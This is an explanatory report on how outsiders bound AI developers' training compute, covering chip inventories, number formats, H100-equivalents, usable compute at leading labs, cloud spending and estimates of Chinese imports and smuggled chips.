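# Bounding Possible Training Compute from Chip Inventories and Power Capacity

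## What is a ceiling on training compute, and how is it calculated?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, estimates that Llama 3.1 405B, a language model Meta released in 2024, took about 3.8×10^25 FLOP to train. Most developers of leading models don't publish their training compute. But training happens on physical chips, so an outsider who can count a company's chips can calculate the most arithmetic they could do in a given time. That maximum is a ceiling on the company's training compute. If the chips could have performed at most 10^26 FLOP in the past year, nobody used them to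 train a 10^27 FLOP model in that year.

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts gradually as the model processes text. For each stretch of text, the chips run the model forward to produce a prediction, then work backward through the same calculation to find how each parameter should change. Running the finished model, whether for customers or the developer's own researchers, is called inference and needs only the forward step. Developers also carry out many experiments and abandoned runs before the final training run, which produces the released model.

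All this work runs on accelerators, processors built for AI arithmetic, such as NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) distinguishes them from gaming graphics cards by their faster links to one another, which allow hundreds or thousands of chips to train one model together for weeks or months.

### Why outsiders want the number and have to infer it

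Governments care about training compute mainly because it is an early, rough sign of what a model can do. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) call it the most suitable metric currently available for identifying models that deserve regulators' attention, because it correlates with capability and risk and is practical to measure. Under the EU's AI Act, a model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

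Hardware is also easier to track than data, algorithms and finished models, which are easy to copy and hard to trace. Large-scale training needs thousands of specialized chips in a data center that draws a great deal of power. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) base their case for compute-based policy on this difference. One policy they sketch is to estimate actors' AI capabilities from public information about their compute. Shavit considers a harder case, in which rival governments agree to limit large training runs and each wants proof that the other is complying.

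The link between compute and capability is loose, and may be getting looser. Erben and colleagues point to better algorithms, which keep lowering the compute that a given capability requires, and to methods that improve a model's answers by spending more computation at inference. They still regard training compute as the best proxy available before a model's release. (Heim is an author of all three of the policy studies above, so their agreement counts for less than it might.)

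Someone inside the company can calculate training compute without considering the hardware. For many language models, it is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, which are the words and word fragments in the training text. The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and the backward pass takes about four. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compared this estimate with a detailed calculation that accounts for the length of the texts. The detailed figure, 4.06×10^25 operations, was only about 6% higher.

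Outsiders seldom have the information needed to calculate a model's training compute. Erben and colleagues observe that developers rarely disclose training compute, and developers may treat a model's architecture and dataset size as trade secrets. Information about hardware is easier to find. Companies publicize chip purchases (Meta announced that it was acquiring 350,000 NVIDIA H100 accelerators), cloud providers keep billing records, and data centers are visible in satellite images.

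### The formula

The calculation from hardware is a product of four factors:

C = N × F × U × T

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of accelerators, F is the rated speed of each accelerator in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), U is utilization, and T is the length of the run in seconds. Rated speed is the manufacturer's stated theoretical peak for the chip. Utilization is the share of that peak used for the model's own calculations. It always falls well short of 100% because chips spend part of their time moving data through memory or waiting for earlier steps to finish.

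The best evidence for N, the number of chips, is a company's statement of how many a building holds. Without one, analysts estimate N from sales, customs or electricity data. Epoch AI, a research institute with public databases of chips and data centers, often divides a site's power capacity by the power that one chip and its share of the surrounding equipment would draw. Ownership is a poor guide to N when developers rent chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) separates the compute that developers use from the compute that they own.

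Analysts can look up F on a data sheet if they know which chip the cluster uses. If they know only the cluster's power capacity, Epoch AI sometimes multiplies it by the speed per watt of the chips the owner is most likely to use. No data sheet lists U or T, so analysts take them from runs whose developers published details. Erben and colleagues give usual ranges of 20% to 60% for utilization and two to four months for the length of a leading run.

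The European Commission (2025) gives the same formula, with different letters, in its July 2025 guidelines on the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models. An annex on how developers should estimate training compute describes a "Hardware-based approach", C = N · L · H · U, where L is the duration in seconds and H is the peak theoretical performance of the hardware. Under the guidelines, if a run uses several types of chip, H is their average peak performance, weighted by the number of each. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer applies the formula to each period separately and adds up the results.

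One of the Commission's examples is an image generator with a billion parameters. Its model card lists 200,000 hours of GPU time on NVIDIA's A100, the predecessor of the H100. The Commission assumes a peak of 3×10^14 FLOP/s and utilization of 50%. Multiplying 200,000 hours by 3,600 seconds per hour, by the peak speed and by one half gives about 10^23 FLOP. The calculation doesn't need a separate chip count because chip-hours already combine N and T.

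These guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission says on its page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* that they will guide how it uses its enforcement powers, which began on 2 August 2026. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, also recognizes the method. Its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute treats multiplying chip-days by peak operations as valid, though less precise than calculating from the model's architecture.

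Under the Commission's formula, a developer need not count failed experiments, exploratory research or safety evaluations toward a model's total. It must count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including data it discards. For example, if it generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must include the compute for all 100. Outsiders who have only a chip count cannot make these distinctions, so their ceiling covers all the computation the chips could have done.

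### Rated speed and number formats

A chip has several rated speeds because its speed depends on how many bits it uses to store each number. Using fewer bits makes each number less precise, but the chip moves less data and can multiply with simpler circuits. Halving the number of bits usually doubles the operations per second. An H100 performs about 0.99×10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 1.979×10^15 on 8-bit numbers. An analyst who knows the chip model, the number of chips and the dates of a run, but not the number format, therefore can't determine F to better than a factor of two.

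The Commission and the Frontier Model Forum both count every operation equally, whatever its precision. Erben and colleagues support this approach on the grounds that, for the same number of operations, a model trained with 32-bit numbers performs only marginally better than one trained with 16-bit numbers. If the same is true of going from 16 bits to 8, a developer that switches can do up to twice as much useful training on the same chips.

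The speeds on data sheets can be misleading. NVIDIA's H100 specifications list 3,958 trillion operations per second for 8-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion for 16-bit numbers. Both figures assume sparsity, a technique that sets half of the parameters in each small group to zero so that the chip can skip them. Without sparsity, both speeds are half as large, according to a footnote on Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100* page, so 1,979 is both the 16-bit speed with sparsity and the 8-bit speed without it. Using 3,958 in the formula for an ordinary 16-bit run overstates the result fourfold.

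Sources disagree about which number format developers use. To the best of Epoch AI's knowledge, most frontier training runs use 8-bit floating-point numbers without sparsity. Erben and colleagues (2025) called 16-bit the industry standard, "at least publicly". Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) described 8-bit training as only emerging and projected from past patterns that it would become standard around 2028. The most likely explanation is that the leading companies switched to 8-bit early and published little about it, but nobody outside them can be sure.

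Analysts choose the number format case by case. To estimate what the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai spent on training, Epoch AI uses the 16-bit speed of the H800, a variant of the H100, unless the developer states that it trained with 8-bit numbers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) also measures clusters in 16-bit operations, so its projection of 2×10^22 FLOP/s for the leading machine of 2030 must be doubled for comparison with an 8-bit figure.

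Training rarely gets the full benefit of a narrower format. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) describes a small language model that did most of its pretraining with a 4-bit recipe. Two halvings from 16 bits would suggest a fourfold gain in speed, but the actual gain was about 20%. Only certain matrix multiplications used 4-bit numbers, while the parameters stayed in 16 bits and the optimizer's running records in 32. In the formula, F rises fourfold and U has to fall to about 30% of its earlier value, so a run with 40% utilization against the 16-bit rating would have 12% against the 4-bit one. A model this small is weak evidence about frontier runs, but it shows why F and U have to refer to the same format. It also means that moving from 16-bit to 8-bit training probably yields somewhat less than a doubling of speed in practice.

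### The H100-equivalent

Most large fleets mix several kinds of chip, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). One H100e is 1.979×10^15 operations per second, the rated 8-bit speed of an H100 without sparsity. For the database *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI divides each chip's 8-bit speed by that figure and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100e.

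The choice of 8 bits rarely affects comparisons between chips, because the speed of most chips changes with number width in the same proportion. It matters when someone converts H100e back into FLOP, because a fleet of one million H100e has a rated speed of about 2×10^21 operations per second with 8-bit numbers and half that with 16-bit numbers. The conversion needs particular care with older chips such as the A100, which has an 8-bit speed only for integers. Epoch AI accepts integer speeds as well as floating-point ones, but large training runs on A100s normally use 16-bit numbers, so the chips' usable speed is half the 8-bit speed used to calculate their H100e figure.

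Epoch AI describes the unit as an imperfect proxy that relies on paper specifications. For inference, the gap between the proxy and actual capacity can be wide. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute had grown 2.6-fold.

### Three uses of the formula: 100,000 chips for 100 days

Suppose a developer has 100,000 H100s. xAI's Memphis cluster was the first to reach that size, in July 2024. That many chips is now a small part of the world's stock, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put at more than 15 million H100e in January 2026.

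The same formula can give a physical ceiling, a practical ceiling or a best estimate of an actual run. The physical ceiling assumes that every chip works at its full rated speed for the whole period. At 8 bits the cluster has a combined speed of 1.98×10^20 FLOP/s, and 100 days contain 8.64 million seconds, so the ceiling is 1.7×10^27 FLOP. No real run comes close to this, but the figure is useful for ruling out larger runs because it requires no assumption about how efficiently the developer uses its chips. It does depend on the length of the period, since a cluster that runs for twice as long can do twice as much computation.

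A practical ceiling assumes performance that a competent developer could achieve, rather than perfect operation. At 35% utilization, the 100,000 chips produce 6×10^26 FLOP in 100 days, or half as much (3×10^26) with 16-bit numbers. This ceiling is easier to exceed than the physical one. A developer that reached 50% utilization would exceed it by more than 40%, and one that trained for another 100 days would reach twice the ceiling.

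A best estimate describes a particular run, so N must be the number of chips used in that run, and the other factors should take their most likely values. Suppose the developer used half of the cluster for its final training run, which lasted 70 days, and the rest to serve users or run experiments. At 35% utilization and 8-bit precision, that run would use 2.1×10^26 FLOP, an eighth of the physical ceiling.

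| Use of the formula | Chips | Number format | Utilization | Days | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical ceiling | 100,000 | 8-bit | 100% | 100 | 1.7×10^27 |
| Practical ceiling | 100,000 | 8-bit | 35% | 100 | 6×10^26 |
| Practical ceiling | 100,000 | 16-bit | 35% | 100 | 3×10^26 |
| Best estimate (invented run) | 50,000 | 8-bit | 35% | 70 | 2.1×10^26 |

A practical ceiling is easily mistaken for a best estimate because both use realistic utilization. Erben and colleagues warn against this when they discuss what a regulator could learn from cloud companies. Multiplying the peak speed of a customer's chips by the available time and an assumed utilization gives only "an upper bound" on the size of the customer's training run, because the customer may have used the chips for something else.

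Epoch AI uses the formula in reverse to calculate the cost of a training run. It divides the model's known FLOP by the GPU's rated speed and utilization to get GPU-hours, then multiplies by an hourly price.

The number format can also determine whether a cluster exceeds a reporting threshold. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 FLOP/s. A cluster of 100,000 H100s is just below that threshold at its 16-bit rating of 9.9×10^19 FLOP/s, but almost twice the threshold at its 8-bit rating.

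### How the errors multiply

Because the formula multiplies its factors, overestimating any one of them by 20% overestimates compute by 20%, and errors in several factors compound. Suppose an analyst estimates the number of chips, N, at 100,000. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for chip sales mostly extend a factor of about 1.5 either side of the median, and a similar margin here would put N between 67,000 and 150,000. Suppose also that utilization is between 20% and 60%, the run lasts 60 to 120 days, and the number format could be 16-bit or 8-bit. The values that minimize compute give 7×10^25 FLOP, while those that maximize it give 1.8×10^27, which is 27 times as much and slightly above the physical ceiling for exactly 100,000 chips and 100 days.

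The four errors are unlikely to all point the same way. If they are independent, they combine on a logarithmic scale as the square root of the sum of their squares. The four ranges above extend from their midpoints by factors of about 1.5, 1.7, 1.4 and 1.4, which combine to a factor of about 2.3 in either direction, or a fivefold range from bottom to top. This is only a rough guide, because it treats a statistical interval, two customary ranges and an either-or question about number formats as the same kind of error. For comparison, the Commission expects developers, who can consult their own logs, to estimate compute to within 30%.

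The errors are not really independent, and some offset each other. A developer that trains in 8 bits gets a higher F but usually a lower U, so an analyst who guesses the format wrong may be off by less than a factor of two, provided the utilization figure matches the assumed format. Errors can also offset when the chip count comes from a building's power capacity. If the analyst assumes an older chip than the building contains, N will be too high, because older chips tend to draw less power, but F will be too low.

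The direction of an error in a ceiling matters as much as its size. Overestimating utilization only makes the ceiling higher than necessary, but missing a whole building makes N too small, so the developer may have carried out a training run larger than the calculated ceiling.

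## How do outsiders count the chips a company can use?

An analyst who needs a chip count for the formula has to choose between owned, operational and usable chips. Owned chips are those the company has bought, including any still in storage. Operational chips are running in a data center, including any that a competitor rents from the company. Usable chips are those a developer can put to work on its own models, including any it rents from someone else. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Google owned about 5.0 million H100e, of which about 3.4 million were operational, and that its AI lab, Google DeepMind, could use about 1.6 million.

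Epoch AI maintains separate datasets of chip sales, chip owners and chip users. It estimates how many chips each manufacturer has sold, divides them among buyers, subtracts those not yet running, and adjusts for renting and for other uses within the same company.

### From revenue to chips sold

Chip makers publish their revenue but rarely their unit sales, so outsiders start by dividing revenue by average price. AMD disclosed more than $5 billion in revenue from its Instinct AI chips in 2024. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) puts the price of the MI300X, AMD's main AI chip at the time, at $10,000 to $15,000. If AMD had sold only this model, $5 billion would mean 330,000 to 500,000 chips. The full calculation covers each model in each quarter and repeats the division many times, drawing revenue, prices and product mix at random from plausible ranges. Revenue is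 uncertain too, because AMD reports its AI chips together with ordinary server processors.

Google designs its TPUs but buys them from Broadcom, which handles their production. Broadcom reported $12.2 billion of AI chip revenue for its 2024 fiscal year, and its executives said that custom accelerators make up roughly 65% to 70% of such revenue, or $8 to $8.5 billion. You and colleagues estimate Google's share of that amount. To convert it into a number of chips, they estimate the price of a TPU by adding Broadcom's profit margin to the estimated production cost. Estimates of total computing power also depend heavily on the mix of TPU models. In January 2026, Epoch AI revised its assumptions about how quickly Google moved to newer TPUs, which raised its estimate of the number of chips by only 5% but its estimate of their total computing power by 36%.

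Estimates for Nvidia chips are the most reliable, because the company has disclosed shipments of its two recent chip generations, Hopper (which includes the H100) and Blackwell. Epoch AI found a coding error that had made its Nvidia prices too high and its chip counts too low. Correcting the error raised its count of H100s and H200s above Nvidia's disclosed figure, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions, and its total ended up almost unchanged.

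Estimates of Amazon's Trainium2 chips show how far off a count can be without such a disclosure. Epoch AI started with two campuses that Amazon had built for Anthropic, which it thought held about 1.3 million of the chips. It assumed that this was about half of all Trainium2s and estimated a total of 2.5 million, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million. The bank Morgan Stanley had estimated from the supply chain that Amazon would get only 1.1 to 1.4 million in 2025, which Epoch AI considered too low. Amazon then disclosed its volumes, and in March 2026 Epoch AI cut its estimate to about 1.4 million, well below its earlier range. The original error was an overestimate, which is safer than an underestimate when setting a ceiling.

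### From chips sold to chips owned

Nvidia supplies most of the world's AI compute to a wide range of buyers. It regularly reports what share of its data center revenue comes from its largest customers, but the group it describes changes. For most of 2025 it reported about 50% for "large cloud service providers", which Epoch AI takes to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. For the quarter ending in January 2026 it reported slightly over 50% for "hyperscalers", a group that also includes Meta. Since the later figure covers more companies, the similar percentages mean that the big buyers' share fell.

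Epoch AI relies on analysts' estimates to divide the total among individual companies. Bloomberg's analysts attributed 19% of Nvidia's revenue to Microsoft and 9.3% to Meta. The research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 of Nvidia's AI chips in 2024 and Meta 224,000. Averaging such estimates and converting them to shares of data center revenue gives about 21% for Microsoft and 11% for Meta.

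Epoch AI used capital spending to check its estimate of Meta's share. If the share had stayed at 11% in 2025, Meta's purchases from Nvidia would have shrunk as a proportion of its total capital spending. That is hard to believe because AI was presumably driving the growth in that spending, so Epoch AI raised its estimate to about 13%.

The largest buyers' share of revenue slightly understates their share of chips, because they get discounts. If they buy a share h of all chips and pay a fraction d less per chip than everyone else, they get (1 − hd)/(1 − d) times as many chips per dollar as the average buyer. If they buy half of all chips at a discount of 5% to 10%, that factor is only 1.03 to 1.06.

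By this method, the five hyperscalers own around 60% of Nvidia AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that they held about 71% of all AI compute, including custom chips such as TPUs, in the last quarter of 2025. The method is much less informative about smaller owners. Dozens of smaller cloud companies and other buyers own roughly a quarter of Nvidia compute, and Epoch AI knows of no comprehensive breakdown of that share.

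Custom chips used to be easy to assign because every TPU went to Google, but outsiders can no longer safely assume that. In September 2026, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts that shipments of Google's Ironwood TPU for Anthropic were increasing, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. Somala and You (2026), in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimate that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, or 2 million H100e. That is more than half the computing power of all the TPUs Google owned at the end of 2025.

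### From owned to operational chips

Nvidia books revenue when it delivers its hardware, often to a company that assembles servers rather than to the final user. Someone then has to build, ship and install the servers. The deployment lag is the time between a chip's sale and its first use in a data center. CoreWeave, a large AI cloud company, disclosed in 2025 that installation took about three months. By the end of the year, it had cut this to "within weeks". There is little other direct evidence. Epoch AI assumes a lag of half a quarter to two quarters, with a median of about one quarter.

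Even a short lag excludes many chips because the stock is growing so fast. If the stock triples in a year, it was 76% of today's size three months ago and 58% six months ago. Google's stock grew even faster in 2025, from about 1.4 million to 5.0 million H100e, so Epoch AI's median estimate is that only 69% of its chips were running at the end of the year. The gap was smaller at CoreWeave, where Epoch AI estimates that about 781,000 of the roughly 852,000 H100e the company had bought were running at that point.

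Sometimes installation is delayed across the whole industry. In early 2025, overheating reportedly held up many installations of Nvidia's GB200 systems for months after cloud companies had received them.

Applying one typical lag to every chip can also underestimate the operational stock, which is more dangerous than overestimating it when the goal is a ceiling. Suppose two-thirds of chips sit in storage for a year after purchase and the rest go into service at once. If the total stock has tripled over the past year, assuming a one-year lag for every chip gives an operational share of one-third. The true share is five-ninths, because a third of the chips bought during the year are already running.

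For the world as a whole, the lag makes a difference of several million chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales at roughly 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. About 16 million were operational if the lag was one quarter, or 12 million if it was two. (Epoch AI's lower total from January 2026 probably left out the most recent sales.)

The stock tripled in 2025, so chip makers sold about 13 million H100e that year. Juniewicz and You (2026) found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. If chip makers sell 2.5 times as much in 2026 as in 2025, the stock will pass 50 million H100e by the end of the year.

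### From Google's chips to DeepMind's

To find out how much a developer can use, an analyst has to subtract the chips its parent company rents out or needs for other work. For Google DeepMind, this is the hardest part of the calculation. Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025 has these steps:

| Quantity | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips Google owned (H100e) | 1.23 million | 0.95–1.58 million |
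| TPUs Google owned (H100e) | 3.73 million | 3.07–4.55 million |
| Total owned (H100e) | 4.98 million | 4.25–5.85 million |
| Share operational | 69% | 55–88% |
| Operational (H100e) | 3.42 million | 2.62–4.55 million |
| DeepMind's share of operational chips | 46% | 32–67% |
| Usable by DeepMind (H100e) | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |

The 46% estimate starts from a statement by Google's chief financial officer that about half of the company's machine learning compute served Google Cloud in 2025. She didn't say whether she was measuring dollars, power or computing speed. DeepMind's models use some of both halves. Google Cloud rents chips to customers such as Anthropic, and it also sells businesses access to Gemini, DeepMind's family of language models. The internal half covers DeepMind's research and Gemini's consumer products, along with advertising, search and everything else. Epoch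 AI assigns DeepMind 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half, which averages to 46%.

The evidence for those two percentages is indirect. Business use of Gemini probably took less than 1 million of the roughly 2 million H100e in the cloud half, since Anthropic was ahead of Google in that market and probably used less than 1 million for all of its inference. For the internal half, Epoch AI uses a spending category in the accounts of Alphabet, Google's parent company, that is mostly shared AI research. Alphabet spent $16.8 billion on it in 2025, nearly as much as OpenAI's $19 billion of research and development expenses, which suggests that DeepMind had about 1 million H100e for research alone. The research firm SemiAnalysis gave a higher estimate, with training for DeepMind taking about 40% of Google's compute, but that would use four-fifths of the internal half and leave little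 for Gemini's consumer products or advertising. Meta, which has about the same advertising revenue as Google, may use half of its AI chips for systems that recommend posts and advertisements. Epoch AI says its estimate of DeepMind's share "involves significant guesswork".

This guesswork accounts for most of the width of the final interval. On a logarithmic scale, the intervals extend either side of their midpoints by a factor of 1.17 for Google's owned chips, 1.26 for the operational share, and 1.45 for DeepMind's share. If the errors are independent, they combine to a factor of 1.59, which matches the published interval. DeepMind's share contributes about 63% of the combined variance, the operational share 25%, and the count of Google's chips 12%. If Google confirmed that DeepMind's share was exactly 46%, the interval would narrow to about 1.2–2.1 million H100e, whereas an exact count of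 the chips Google owned would barely narrow it.

The choice between owned, operational and usable chips changes a compute ceiling more than most of these errors do. With the earlier assumptions of 100 days, 8-bit numbers and 35% utilization, the three counts give 3.0×10^28, 2.0×10^28 and 9.5×10^27 FLOP, if all the chips could work on one run. The last figure is what DeepMind could do with its estimated allocation. The operational fleet is a better starting point for limiting what Google could do if it gave DeepMind everything, and an analyst should use the top of that fleet's interval (4.55 million H100e) rather than the median.

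### How much the leading developers can use

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five leading developers at the end of 2025:

| Developer | Usable H100e (median) | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own disclosure of power capacity |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips and a guess at DeepMind's share |
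| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips and a guess at the lab's share |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Company statements about two data centers |

The medians add up to 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the operational world total if the lag was one quarter. With a lag of two quarters, the world total falls to 12 million and the estimates for DeepMind and Meta's lab also fall, which puts the five at a little under half. OpenAI alone had 10% to 15% of the world total.

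SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because nearly all its chips were in two data centers whose contents the company has described. The methodology page gives a slightly higher median, 635,000. Meta's lab has the same problem as DeepMind. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e and had about 1.7 million running, but Epoch AI's estimate that the lab used roughly half of them rests partly on analysts' offhand podcast remarks. Epoch AI then adds about 90,000 H100e that Meta may have rented from cloud companies.

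Renting can change these numbers quickly without anyone buying a chip. In May 2026 SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, agreed to rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data center, which has about 280,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2. By the middle of the year SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e, but only around 1.1 million were still available to SpaceXAI. Counting chips by owner would credit Anthropic with none of the chips it rented, and adding the chips SpaceX owns to those Anthropic can use would count Colossus 1 twice.

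Some rented capacity is also of little use for training. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers. Anthropic pays for that computing, so Epoch AI includes it in Anthropic's total, of which it made up roughly 10% in 2025. OpenAI didn't pay for the chips on which Microsoft ran OpenAI's models, so Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI probably leaves them out. Including them might raise that estimate by as much as 25%. In both cases the developer may not have been able to use the chips for training instead.

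### Checking the count against cloud spending

If a developer rents its chips, outsiders can make a separate estimate from its spending. They divide the yearly rate of spending by the price of renting one H100e for a year, which is the hourly price times 8,760 hours. Anthropic reportedly spent $2.5 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. Epoch AI infers that it was spending about $3.6 billion a year at the end of 2024. At $1.95 per H100e-hour, that pays for about 209,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 145,000 to 298,000.

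For the end of 2025, Epoch AI relies mainly on power instead. OpenAI told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, compared with OpenAI's 1.9. Epoch AI converts the 1.4 gigawatts to 1.19 million H100e. The problem is that Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power capacity, but its cloud spending was only 42% of OpenAI's $16.3 billion.

The memo's estimate of Anthropic's compute is higher than the one based on Anthropic's spending, even though OpenAI had a motive to make Anthropic look small. Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* describes how OpenAI promoted its lead. Data center capacity also supports the higher figure. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's two campuses for Anthropic provided 500,000 to 700,000 H100e by the end of 2025, and Anthropic also rented many Nvidia chips and TPUs.

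Differences in timing and price could explain the whole gap. If both fleets grew at steady exponential rates during 2025, Anthropic's from 209,000 to 1.19 million H100e and OpenAI's from 384,000 to 1.74 million, Anthropic would have averaged about 560,000 over the year and paid $1.38 per H100e-hour, while OpenAI would have averaged about 900,000 and paid $2.07. The two kinds of evidence therefore agree if Anthropic paid a third less than OpenAI for the same rated speed.

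That is plausible, because Amazon's chips are cheap. SemiAnalysis estimates that a Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000, while an H100, which is about 1.5 times as fast, sells for more than $20,000. OpenAI's price is odder, since long contracts for Nvidia chips cost about $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour in August 2025. OpenAI may have signed many of its contracts earlier, when prices were higher. The comparison is not fully independent, because Anthropic's starting figure of 209,000 comes from spending.

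Spending has become harder to convert into chips since then. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. About $5 billion of that went on short-term capacity that cost much more than similar capacity under multi-year contracts, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026), a Chinese news report on a company filing.

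Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 for 110,000 GPUs, which Epoch AI takes to be about 280,000 H100e. That works out at $4.50 per H100e-hour, more than three times the price implied for Anthropic in 2025. Anthropic's third-quarter spending would pay for about 3.2 million H100e at the 2025 price, about 1 million at SpaceX's price, or about 2.1 million if half the money were spent at each price.

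## What do import records and production limits show where sales are not disclosed?

Counting chips from company disclosures works much less well in China. Huawei, the country's largest designer of AI chips, doesn't publish sales of its Ascend accelerators, and smugglers publish nothing. The United States has barred exports of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022, so much of the country's stock arrived by routes that people had reason to hide. An analyst has to add it up from a balance:

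usable stock = legal imports + diverted imports + domestic production + chips rented abroad − re-exports − retired chips

The evidence is best for legal imports, because the sellers are public companies. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) estimate that roughly one million Nvidia chips were legally delivered in 2024, compared with the 200,000 Ascend 910Bs that Huawei reportedly made. Most of the Nvidia chips were H800s and H20s, which Nvidia weakened to comply with US rules. Chinese buyers spent almost $18 billion on H20s but got only about 220,000 H100e because the chip is so slow, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

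The evidence that Chinese developers rent chips abroad is mostly anecdotal. Fortune (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to build models on Nvidia chips in local data centers and bring the models home. US rules generally allow Chinese companies to rent chips abroad. Chips rented abroad add to what Chinese developers can use, but they are not included in a count of chips inside China.

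Subtracting re-exported and retired chips would probably lower the total only slightly. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire found no evidence of any Chinese company running a large cluster of AI chips in its own data center abroad, which is where re-exported chips would most likely go. Chips old enough to retire are slow by current standards, so counting them barely raises the total.

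### What customs data can and cannot show

Customs records sort goods by tariff code. According to World Trade Atlas, a trade data site, the international codes cover processors, memory and computer assemblies in general, so they can't separate AI accelerators from ordinary chips and PCs.

The records also give values, which are hard to convert into computing power. In Epoch AI's list of smuggling cases, H100s cost about $25,000 each at the manufacturer's price, a batch of mostly newer B200s cost about $15,000 per H100e, and H20s cost more than $80,000 per H100e. A billion dollars on a customs form could therefore represent anywhere from 12,000 to more than 65,000 H100e.

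Transit countries also make export records harder to interpret. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, compared with $402 million in March 2024 and $3.4 million in March 2023. Malaysia was building data centers at the time but was also a suspected smuggling route, and Taiwan's figures can't show how many of the machines stayed there.

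Epoch AI's database of AI chip imports combines customs records with estimates of domestic production. The method depends on most advanced AI chips passing through one customs system. They do so because companies package nearly all of them in Taiwan, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. China's share by number of chips is higher, about 18%, which means that the average chip in China is about half as fast as the average chip elsewhere.

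Researchers can also compare the trade records of the importing and exporting countries. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the mismatch. Malaysia has required permits for shipping US AI chips since 2025, and US law gave exporters a motive to hide the destination before then. Selling these chips is legal inside China, so importers have little reason to misreport them to Chinese customs.

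At $15,000 to $25,000 per H100e, the missing $3.2 billion would buy roughly 130,000 to 210,000 H100e, though some of the servers may not have contained AI chips. Part of the gap also has an innocent explanation. Customs offices usually record imports by country of origin and exports by last known destination, so a server that travels from Malaysia to China through Hong Kong can appear in one country's figures and not the other's.

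Records of individual shipments are much more precise because they often name the product and the buyer, but their coverage is limited. All Eyes on Wagner (2025), an investigative group, used them to find six shipments of A100s and H100s to two Chinese companies, worth $642,060 in total. That would buy about 26 H100s.

The largest such count is for Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Bloomberg's reporters found that it had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware containing at least 136,000 GPUs, but Nvidia located the equivalent of about 86,000 in its own inspections. The missing 50,000 or so GPUs equal about 111,000 H100e. Some may have been in storage or in transit, and nobody has shown publicly that they reached China.

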